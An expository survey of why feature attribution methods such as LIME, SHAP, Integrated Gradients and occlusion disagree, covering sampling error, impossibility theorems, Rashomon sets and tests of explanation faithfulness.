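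When an attribution method replaces missing features with values drawn to fit the known ones, its results also depend on which features are being explained. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index. When they added the index to the list of features to be explained, it received credit and the other features' scores fell, although the model had not changed.

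People who report "the Shapley value" of a correlated feature therefore give an incomplete definition unless they specify whether it is conditional or interventional. Researchers don't agree on a default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while Sarpong and Commey (2026) recommend the interventional version as the default for tabular data. Two analysts who each follow current advice could easily produce conflicting explanations.

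### Sampling error

LIME and KernelSHAP sample altered inputs at random, so part of any difference between them may be due to chance. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, using 1,000 altered copies each time to find the top five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order varied. If a single run of LIME had disagreed with SHAP about the fourth feature, that would have been very weak evidence of a real difference between the methods.

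According to *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), KernelSHAP's usual software samples 2d + 2,048 sets of features by default, where d is the number of features. That is enough to cover every possible set when there are 11 features or fewer, but only about 0.2% of them when there are 20.

Researchers can measure random error by running each method several times with different random seeds, then once with a much larger sample, while keeping everything else fixed. Random error typically halves when the sample is four times as large, so a run with ten or twenty times the usual sample makes a good reference. If two runs of LIME differ from each other as much as LIME differs from SHAP, random error alone could explain the disagreement. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* uses the variation between seeds as a noise floor for judging the effect of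 changing the features.

KernelSHAP uses two samples, one of feature sets and one of people in the background dataset. Enlarging only the first gives a very precise comparison between this applicant and, say, the 40 people who happened to be in the background dataset.

Checking the ranking as well as the scores is also important, because the top three features can keep changing after the scores look stable. Hwang and colleagues repeated KernelSHAP on a large credit dataset and found that, for one type of neural network, the top-three lists differed by more than the study's reference threshold in up to 49% of comparisons.

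Some rankings don't stabilize within a practical number of samples. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* tests procedures that keep sampling until the top ranks are stable. On one dataset, with a limit of 50,000 samples, the researchers couldn't find 30 test cases in which the top two ranks stabilized, so they used training cases instead.

Integrated Gradients doesn't sample at random, so the equivalent check is whether its attributions satisfy completeness.

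### Eight methods as one calculation

Two methods that pass the first three steps can still differ in which altered inputs they examine and what they do with the results. Han and colleagues show that eight common methods are versions of a single calculation. Each one looks for the linear model g that best imitates the black box f around the input x:

g* = the g that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) over ξ drawn from Z

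Here ξ is a random alteration of the input, Z is the distribution it comes from, which defines the neighbourhood, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how badly g imitates f on the altered input. The weights of g* are the attributions. The methods differ only in Z and ℓ:

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus random noise, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
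| SmoothGrad | x plus random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | x plus random noise | Predictions |
| Gradient times input | x multiplied by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | x multiplied by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Occlusion | x with one random feature set to zero | Drop in the prediction |
| LIME | x with random features set to zero, under LIME's weights | Predictions |
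| KernelSHAP | x with random features set to zero, under the Shapley weights | Predictions |

C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise to features instead of removing them. SmoothGrad illustrates why the scheme works. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so matching its slopes to the black box's means choosing the one set closest to the black box's slopes at all the noisy copies of the input. Under squared distance, the best choice is the average of those slopes, which is what SmoothGrad computes. Integrated Gradients instead averages the slopes at scaled-down copies of the input, which lie on the line from zero to the input.

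The table also helps identify the cause of a conflict. SmoothGrad and C-LIME use the same neighbourhood and differ only in the loss. With enough samples they give the same result, so any conflict between them comes from sampling error. LIME and KernelSHAP alter inputs in the same way but weight them differently, so a conflict between them means the weights matter for this prediction.

Some methods don't fit the scheme, including guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. The table also assumes a baseline of zero.

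### No free lunch

Han and colleagues use this scheme to prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d.

The proof defines a new neighbourhood as the straight line from x to the input where the explanation is most wrong. The largest error on that line is therefore the explanation's worst error anywhere. It can't be smaller than d, because d is the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve.

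Fertiliser in the crop example shows this. Its effect is 4a(1 − a), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as the dose goes from 0 to 1. Every straight line is off by at least 0.5 somewhere in that range, so d is 0.5. The gradient at the actual dose of 0.7 gives a line that is accurate nearby but off by 1.96 at a dose of zero. Integrated Gradients gives the line that meets the curve at zero and at the actual dose, but this line is off by about 0.5 halfway between them and by 1.2 at a full dose.

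The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may contain only inputs that nobody cares about, and if the model is linear, d is 0 and the theorem rules out nothing. Their experiment on a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features is more useful in practice. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and checked how little the prediction changed. Each group of methods did best in the kind of neighbourhood it was built for, SmoothGrad and the gradient with added noise, and the others they compared, such as LIME and Integrated Gradients, with features set to zero.

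### Choosing by input type

Han and colleagues also offer a rule for choosing a method. If the black box is itself linear, a good method should recover its weights. Applied to different kinds of input, the rule gives this advice:

- For continuous features, use the gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input also qualify if the user leaves out the multiplication by the input.
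- For features that are either present or absent, use LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion.
- For features with several separate values, none of the eight is suitable, and the user should design a method with a matching neighbourhood.

Part of the argument against using LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion for continuous features is that they miss behaviour like the peak in the fertiliser curve. If the model is a sine wave that crosses zero at the input, they even make the feature look irrelevant.

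The rule helps rule out methods that make no sense for the data, such as those that add a little noise to a yes-or-no answer. For continuous features, however, it rests on the assumption that an explanation should measure sensitivity rather than contribution. In a linear model, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero returns each weight times the feature's value, which Han and colleagues count as a failure to recover the model. Koenen and Wright assume instead that an ideal method should return something proportional to the weight times the value, so they judge the gradient unsuitable for measuring contributions. The rule is therefore not a good reason to reject Integrated Gradients when the goal is to find out what a feature contributed.

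### Interactions and regions of agreement

In the crop example, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values pass the first three steps of the protocol. They explain the same yield with the same features and the same baseline of zeros, and none of them needs random sampling. They still divide the credit for water differently, because rain and irrigation can substitute for each other in the model. If every feature had a separate effect, as sunlight does, the three methods would agree.

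This seems to contradict the principle that disagreement is informative only when the methods' settings match. Sarpong and Commey include even the path and the set of altered inputs in those settings. Taken literally, the principle would make almost every conflict uninformative, because two methods that shared all those settings would be practically the same method. The protocol is looser than the principle, and this makes it better, because some conflicts between methods with different settings are informative. If two methods must agree on any model without interactions but disagree on this one, the user learns that this model has interactions.

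According to *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026), two methods that remove features and explain the same thing can differ only in the removal rule, which here includes the baseline, or in how they handle interactions. They can handle interactions in three ways. A pure effect is what a feature adds to the prediction when all the others are absent. A full effect is what the prediction loses when only that feature is absent, as in occlusion. Shapley values lie in between and count a share of each interaction.

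Their example is the model f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄. X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, X₁ averages zero, and X₄ tends to be high when X₃ is high. When all four features equal 1, the pure effect of X₁ is 0, because X₂ is as likely to reverse X₁'s effect as not. The full effect of X₁ is 3, and its Shapley value with independent draws is 1.5. These three values differ only because X₁ interacts with X₂. For X₄, the conflict comes only from the removal rule. Its pure effect is 2 with independent draws and about 2.76 with draws that fit X₄ = 1, because a high X₄ suggests a high X₃.

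GRANITE then grows a small decision tree to find regions of the data where the two explanations agree, choosing each split to reduce the disagreement as much as possible. In the example, splitting on X₂ makes the model's dependence on X₁ a straight line in each region, and all three scores for X₁ become 3.

Herbinger and colleagues tested this on hourly bicycle rentals with three types of model. After up to three levels of splits, which give at most eight regions, 3 to 4% of the original disagreement about interactions remained for explanations of single predictions. For disagreement about the removal rule, 11 to 16% remained. One important split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon, so no single description of the hour's effect could fit both.

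The splits show where a conflict comes from, but the resulting agreement needs more careful interpretation because each region has its own baseline. In the region where X₃ is 1, both removal rules give X₄ a score of 0 instead of 2 or 2.76, because X₄'s value of 1 is average there. The feature that defines a region also gets no credit inside it, so X₂ scores 0 in both of its regions even though it determines whether X₁ raises or lowers the prediction. The methods agree partly because their scores now describe effects only within a region, so readers need to see the region along with the scores.

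The search works best when effects change abruptly. When they change gradually, it may need so many regions that the result is no easier to understand than the original conflict.

### Are most conflicts differences of question?

Most of this evidence supports the view that conflicting methods usually measure different things, so more than one explanation can be correct. The gradient and Integrated Gradients measure different quantities, the two versions of Shapley values define a feature's absence differently, and methods often agree more closely when they use the same baseline.

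The view doesn't cover every conflict, because some come from sampling error. It is also too easy to apply afterwards, because any two settings, even the worst ones, can be described as two different questions. For example, filling a patch of land with the darkest radar value shows what would happen if a pond appeared there, which isn't what someone asking why the network saw a flood wants to know. None of these papers measures what share of real conflicts disappears once the settings match.

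The more practical objection is that users rarely know which question they asked, so telling them that both methods are right about different questions rarely helps. Sarpong and Commey themselves write that "users rarely see" the underlying choices, because the software makes them by default. Schlegel and Hänsch cite a finding by Mamalakis and colleagues that geoscientists often overlook the choice of baseline. Han and colleagues note that practitioners facing a conflict fall back on rules of thumb such as personal preference.

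This view therefore explains conflicts convincingly but offers little reassurance. The user can attribute a conflict to different questions only after writing out both questions and seeing that they differ. For the refused loan, one might be "How much did income lower this applicant's score, compared with the average applicant?" and the other "How much would the score change if income rose slightly?" An applicant deciding what to do next can choose between those. If neither question matters for the decision, the user should drop both explanations, even if they agree. If the questions are the same and the answers still differ after a larger run, the conflict is real.

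## What no attribution method can guarantee

Matching the settings can make a conflict disappear. SHAP and Integrated Gradients may then both give a refused applicant's income a large positive attribution, and the applicant will probably conclude that earning more would help. That conclusion doesn't follow from either attribution, even when the two agree.

### One attribution, different slopes

A complete attribution method can give a feature the same score in two models that respond in opposite directions to a small change in that feature. For example, suppose two models each have a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls just as steeply, reaching 1 at x = 1. Both models predict 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to that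 difference, so every complete method gives the only feature a score of 1 in both models, even though the slope at the input is 1 in A and −2 in B.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose model C is identical to A from x = 0.9 upwards but outputs 3 at x = 0. A and C behave identically near the input, but their attributions have opposite signs.

| Model | Prediction at baseline | Prediction at input | Attribution | Slope at input |
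|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

In the crop example, fertiliser has the same mismatch, with an attribution of +0.84 and a slope of −1.6. One might hope that such cases are rare, or that a clever enough way of reading the attributions could account for them.

### The theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that if an attribution method is both complete and linear, no way of interpreting its attributions can work for every model in a rich class. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate effects, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own effect were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties under mild smoothness conditions, and so does SHAP with independent draws.

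They treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases near the input. The user sees the attributions and answers by any rule at all, including one that involves tossing a coin. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- specificity, the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models that rise;
- sensitivity, the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models that fall.

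A perfect rule would score 1 on both. Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both, and someone who always answers "falls" scores 0 and 1. These guessing strategies always add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Models A and B have the same attribution, so any rule must answer "falls" with the same probability p for both. The rule is correct with probability 1 − p on A and p on B. These probabilities add up to 1, and the rule's accuracy in the worst cases can't be higher than its accuracy on these two models.

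The full proof builds such a pair for any two behaviours a user might want to distinguish. It fixes the model's behaviour near the input, then adds a straight piece further away and adjusts its slope until the attribution equals any chosen number. Linearity lets the proof do this one feature at a time.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. With SHAP, one person in the background dataset with a value outside that range can be enough. Second, the class of possible models must include functions like B, which have any chosen behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

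Occlusion isn't complete, but it has the same weakness. The models in the proof have no interactions, so occlusion gives the same scores on them as SHAP with the same baseline. The theorem doesn't cover the version of SHAP that draws values to fit the remaining features, because that version can give credit to a feature the model ignores and so isn't linear in this sense. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it but have not proved one.

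The theorem also applies to whether a feature matters at all, such as whether a watermark affects a model that reads X-rays. "Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" criticises an analysis of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this analysis, because it needs features with more than a few possible values and a criterion is either applied or not. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion's Shapley value can be zero when it helps alongside some criteria and hurts alongside others.

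### A worst case, not a contradiction

This result shows that no method with both completeness and linearity can offer a guarantee, across a rich class of models, about what happens when a feature changes. The two axioms are compatible with each other, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove in an appendix that SHAP satisfies both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misdescribes the result as a proof that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist".

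Specificity and sensitivity are defined here by the worst case, so a rule that worked for every model except B would still fail the test. Networks are not trained to be as misleading as possible, so although the theorem rules out a guarantee, it doesn't by itself show that SHAP often misleads people.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also analyse an average case. One example is the model f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The input is 1, and the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6. The attribution is then 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. Using the attribution's sign to predict whether the output rises or falls as x increases from 1 is therefore only slightly better than always answering "falls", which is wrong about 31% of the time.

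Some extra knowledge does restore the inference:

- If the model is linear, dividing the attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the slope exactly.
- If the output can only ever rise or only ever fall as the feature increases, the attribution from a single baseline shows which. Some lenders build models with this constraint, and it rules out B.
- If the question is about a very small change, the gradient answers it, although the gradient is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline.

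A general limit on the model's steepness is not enough, because B is never steeper than 2 and a network allowed slopes of 2 can match it.

This result is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues because the failure is in the neighbourhood the user asked about, whereas their theorem shows only that an explanation must fail in some neighbourhood.

### Tests on eight datasets

Trained models might be much better behaved than the theorem allows for, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of shellfish), and three were standard collections of small images. For 20 test examples per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. This gave them the true answers to two questions: whether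 raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the feature was among the 20% of features to which the output was most sensitive.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was about as good as guessing on the image data.

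The result for the first question is less damning than it looks, because the test treated a larger attribution as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. Even in a linear model, SHAP multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between its value and the average, so a feature with a positive weight gets a negative attribution for anyone below average. Inferring the direction of the feature's effect from that sign would be wrong for about half of all people. Integrated Gradients has the same problem when its baseline is each feature's average. When the baseline is each feature's minimum, the difference is never negative, and this version generally did better. Users could avoid this error by checking whether a feature's value is above or below the baseline, though many people read attributions the way the test did.

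The second question used only the size of the attribution, so signs can't explain the poor results there. The image results are harder to interpret because the team tested single pixels, ten per image, and a single pixel may hardly affect a classifier. With smaller changes, the output sometimes stayed the same within the computer's precision.

The tests also use a version of LIME that works like C-LIME, a local method suited to questions about small changes. We can infer little from its good results on tabular data about the removal-based version in common use.

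### When an explanation is informative

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more generally whether a local explanation reveals anything about the model beyond the prediction itself. Their answer depends on what the user already knows.

Start with the set F of all models the user considers possible. Seeing the prediction for one input x₀ leaves only the models that make the same prediction there. Seeing the explanation as well leaves only those that also have the same explanation. An explanation is informative if this last step makes the set of remaining models less complex, and the measure of complexity is how well the set can fit random labels:

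Rₙ(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here the xᵢ are n random inputs and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If some function in the set can match almost any pattern of random labels, the set is complex and the user knows very little about the model. The explanation has to reduce this flexibility, even if only slightly, and not just rule out a few functions.

The gradient fails this test if the user knows only that the model is differentiable and its output is bounded. Any function can be bent in a tiny region around x₀ to have any gradient there, while staying the same almost everywhere else. Ruling this out requires a limit on how fast the slope changes, as well as on the slope itself, so that the slope at x₀ carries over to nearby inputs. The gradient does succeed for very small changes to the input, but how small they must be depends on how quickly the slope changes,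 which can't be determined from the gradient.

SHAP uses predictions from much more of the input space, but it also fails if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average prediction and on its predictions for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A deep tree can fit any pattern of labels on the inputs that share none. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows the tree has limited depth.

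The most surprising case is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. With no interactions to divide, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to the prediction exactly. Yet Günther and colleagues prove that the explanation is uninformative if the separate effects can be arbitrarily deep trees. It gives the exact contribution of this applicant's income but implies almost nothing about what any other income would contribute.

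This standard is fair for an auditor who wants to learn how a model behaves, but demanding for someone who wants to know how one prediction divides up, because facts about a single input don't count toward it. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose more than a single list of scores. They could add, for example, a limit on the model's complexity or a guarantee that the explanation stays nearly the same within a stated distance of the input. For models with bounded slopes, such a stability guarantee makes the gradient informative.

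### Equally good models, different rankings

The limits so far apply even when the model is fixed. Another arises when several models would do the job equally well. Researchers call a collection of models with nearly the best achievable accuracy a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime.

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, and good models differ in how they use them:

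- it is faithful, so a feature with a larger attribution in a model ranks higher;
- it is stable, so the ranking is the same for every good model;
- it is complete, which here means that it puts every pair of features in order and has nothing to do with attributions adding up.

The proof takes four lines. Suppose income has a larger attribution than debt in one good model and a smaller one in another. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

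Caraker and colleagues found that good models ranked some pairs of features in opposite orders in 68% of 77 public datasets. In 50 models of a breast cancer dataset, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" (correlation 0.98) swapped places in 48% of comparisons. Correlation alone doesn't cause these reversals. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance swapped only 2% of the time, and a set of loan records with three groups of correlated features had no such reversals.

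Some of the instability came from the test data, which also changed between runs. Keeping the test set fixed reduced the number of unstable pairs in the cancer data from 162 to 102 out of 435. For neural networks the number was 380. Sampling error in KernelSHAP can't explain most of that, because repeated runs on one fixed network gave only 47 unstable pairs.

The theorem is about rankings for a whole dataset, but the same four-line argument applies to a single prediction. In a simulation with five correlated types of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 credit models and compared each model's top reason for refusing an applicant. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which model was used.

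Each SHAP ranking can still be faithful to its own model. The conflict is about which model to explain, so changing the attribution method won't settle it. A ranking that allows ties can avoid the theorem's conclusion, because it doesn't have to rank either income or debt above the other.

### How much do accurate models differ?

Thackshanaramana's study of 24 datasets compared feature attributions for four tree-based models and a logistic regression, using only cases where all five made the same prediction, about 68% of the test data. Agreement was weak in more than a third of comparisons. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models, but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. At least one of the top three features differed in 77% of comparisons.

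For 200 people in a census dataset, explanations of XGBoost, a tree-based model, consistently attributed predicted income to marital status, relationship and occupation. Explanations of a logistic regression attributed it to education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find a warning sign only in the logistic regression's explanations.

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model is the main cause, citing a test in which retrained copies of XGBoost agreed perfectly. That test is weak. With its default settings, XGBoost uses all the data for every tree, so changing the random seed changes nothing and the copies are the same model. A further comparison that included neural networks is more revealing:

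| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural network | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Tree-based and neural network | 0.51 | 48.8% |

Two neural networks disagree almost as much as a linear model and a tree-based one, so model type can't fully explain the disagreement.

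The gap between trees and logistic regression may also be partly due to the attribution methods. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and these can use different removal rules. The models also differed slightly in accuracy, at about 82 to 83% for the trees and 79% for the logistic regression. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* warns more generally that low agreement between attributions is not conclusive evidence that two models work differently.

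The problem matters most when people use a model to learn about the world. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity differ on which genes matter. A researcher who explains only one of these models may report genes that another equally accurate model would not support.

### What agreement between complete methods is worth

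SHAP and Integrated Gradients with the same baseline can differ only when features interact, so a match between them may show that interactions had little effect on this prediction. A match does not show how the model's output would change if the input changed slightly.

SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other complete and linear method give 1 for both model A and model B, so agreement among them doesn't help distinguish the two models, however many are run.

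The gradient can separate A from B, so here a conflict is more useful than agreement. If Integrated Gradients gives income a positive attribution from a single baseline below the applicant's income, but the gradient at the applicant's income is negative, then the effect of income must change direction somewhere along the path. Two matching positive attributions do not justify advising the refused applicant to earn more. That advice needs evidence of what the model predicts at a higher income, which the bank can get by raising the income in the input and running the model again.

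## Testing conflicting explanations against the model

Each test checks a particular claim about the model, so the first step is to turn the conflict into claims that a test could disprove. Running the model again with a higher income, for example, takes seconds and needs no attribution method. Other tests need more computation, from running the model on a few hundred altered inputs to training a new network.

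### Changing the disputed feature

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model repeatedly. For a disputed feature, this comes down to five steps:

1. Write down what each explanation seems to imply, such as "a higher income would lower this applicant's risk".
2. Choose the range over which the feature could plausibly change for this person.
3. Make about 20 copies of the input that differ only in that feature, spaced evenly over the range.
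4. Run the model on all of them and plot the output against the feature.
5. Repeat while also changing any feature that might substitute for the disputed one or normally moves with it.

In the crop example, varying fertiliser from 0 to 1 traces its whole curve, so a farmer can read the best dose from the plot. Neither the gradient nor Integrated Gradients gives that dose. Varying irrigation alone gives a flat line because its effect appears only with less rain, which is why the fifth step matters.

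Querying the model can't settle how to divide credit between its inputs. Someone who ran it on every combination of rain and irrigation would know everything about how it uses water, but could still use those same outputs to give irrigation a credit of 0 (occlusion), 0.25 (Shapley values) or 0.333 (Integrated Gradients).

The number of queries depends on how abruptly the model can change. Suppose the output can't change by more than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε somewhere in a range of width δ. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that n random queries can detect it with probability

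1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

without ever raising a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. For ten features that can all change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the paper puts the cost at roughly 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Few users know L for their own network, so a narrow spike between the queried values could still escape them.

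### Randomising the weights or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether an explanation depends on the model at all. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time, and compares the explanations before and after. The second shuffles the training labels, trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its explanations with those of the properly trained network. Randomising weights takes little compute, but the label test needs a full round of training.

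The tests used image classifiers ranging from small digit recognisers to Inception v3, a large network for photographs. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation's maps barely changed when the model's weights were randomised, and the same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's. Both methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

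Integrated Gradients and gradient times input passed or failed the randomisation test depending on how the researchers compared the maps. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the outline was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's shape appears in the map whatever the gradient is. Anyone who looks only at which pixels are highlighted could mistake a map from a randomised network for a real explanation.

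In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that ordinary image collections make the test unfair. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map highlights it, and a random network's map may reasonably do the same. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for that network and a random one.

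Guided backpropagation therefore doesn't ignore the model in every case. The original failure still matters for ordinary images, where a user couldn't tell from the map whether the network had learned anything. But the objection also shows that passing the test is weak evidence for a method. Randomisation can rule out a method, but it can't show which to trust when two methods that pass, such as the gradient and Grad-CAM, conflict.

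*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other ways of explaining networks. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparently meaningful brain activity, because the standard analysis had not corrected for making many comparisons. The paper proposes choosing a score T for how well an explanation fits, computing it for the trained network and for B randomised copies, and calculating

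p = (1 + number of random copies whose T is at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised copies of a model, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. The paper's experiments use probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. At every layer of the language model BERT, probes could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model.

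For attribution methods, the paper suggests using the correlation between the attributions and the measured effects of changing features as T. This works poorly for choosing a method, because a faithful method should also describe a random network accurately. If the effects are measured by removing one feature at a time, the correlation for occlusion is 1 on every network, trained or random, so p is 1. The calculation is more useful for testing a claim about the network itself, such as that it has learned to rely on a certain word.

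### Removing features and scoring the result

A deletion test removes features in the order an explanation ranks them and records how far the prediction falls. Let s(x) be the model's score for the class it predicted. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give a common version, which they average over all images:

deletion = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [s(x) − s(x without the top k features)], for k = 1 to L

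An insertion test runs the other way. It starts from the baseline, restores features in the same order and averages the score. In both tests, a higher result is better. Researchers who work with text often use a single step and a chosen set of words R:

- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R), where higher is better;
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone), where lower is better.

These scores use only the order or choice of features. Infidelity also uses the numbers. As Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it, the formula is

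infidelity = E[ (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

Here φ is the list of attributions, I is a random change to the input, and φ·I is the change in output predicted from the attributions. A lower score is better. The formula treats attributions as slopes, so if a method gives contributions instead, the user must first divide each one by the feature's distance from its baseline.

Deletion and insertion can disagree even on the crop example. With zeros as replacements, the scores are:

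| Order of features | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser, sunlight, rain, irrigation (occlusion) | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| Fertiliser, rain, sunlight, irrigation (Integrated Gradients, Shapley values) | 1.31 | 1.51 |

Occlusion scores better on the deletion test because removing the sunlight lowers the model's output by 0.6, while removing the rain lowers it by only 0.5 as long as the irrigation remains. It scores worse on the insertion test because adding rain to a dry field raises the output by 1.

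Like occlusion, both tests may use unrealistic inputs. Tomsett and colleagues point out that nobody can tell in advance which replacement will keep an image realistic.

One way around this is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), a procedure by Hooker and colleagues that Tomsett and colleagues describe. ROAR uses an attribution method to score the pixels of every training image, replaces the highest-ranked ones, and trains a new network from the same starting weights on the altered images. If accuracy falls a lot, the attribution method found pixels that matter. The replacements are no longer unfamiliar inputs, because the new network was trained on images that contain them.

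ROAR requires retraining for every amount removed, and it scores a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show which explanation of one refused loan is right. It also measures the accuracy of retrained networks, not the original one. Suppose a model relies on rain, and irrigation closely follows rain in the data. A network trained without rain would learn to use irrigation, and its accuracy would hardly fall, even though the explanation that ranked rain first was right about the original model.

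### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can test attribution methods against a known answer by planting a predictive feature in the training data. For example, they could print a small mark on every X-ray that shows disease, train a network on these images, and see which methods find the mark. They would first need to confirm that adding the mark to a healthy X-ray changes the network's prediction, because the network may not have learned to use it.

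Yona and Greenfeld built similar tasks. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Each network reached 99% accuracy, which is possible only by using the right object, so the researchers knew what a correct map should highlight. In their example maps, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted that object. Both methods also highlighted the correct image in pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label.

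This evidence for guided backpropagation is encouraging but thin. It covers two methods and a few maps judged by eye, and the network for paired photographs was only about 77% accurate, so it may not have fully learned the intended rule. A shortcut is also easy to find when it is a separate object in its own part of the picture. LIME, for example, might find a watermark but miss a sepia tint. A planted shortcut should therefore resemble the kind the user is worried about.

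### The tests conflict too

Tomsett and colleagues checked whether faithfulness tests agree with one another. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested four attribution methods on all 10,000 test images, with an edge detector as a control. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input scored best if they replaced those pixels with the average colour, and SHAP scored best if they used a random colour.

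They then deleted the least relevant pixels first, where a good method should cause the smallest drop. The ranking reversed: the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, did best, and gradient times input came last. Because the edge detector doesn't use the network at all, its success suggests that this is a poor test of faithfulness to the network.

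Negative scores and the network's already high confidence partly explain the reversal. SHAP and gradient times input give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, so deleting the "least relevant" pixels first removed those that counted most against it, rather than those with no effect. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its confidence had little room to rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, these two methods did better than random deletion. Removing the pixels with scores closest to zero would have tested a different claim, that those pixels have no effect.

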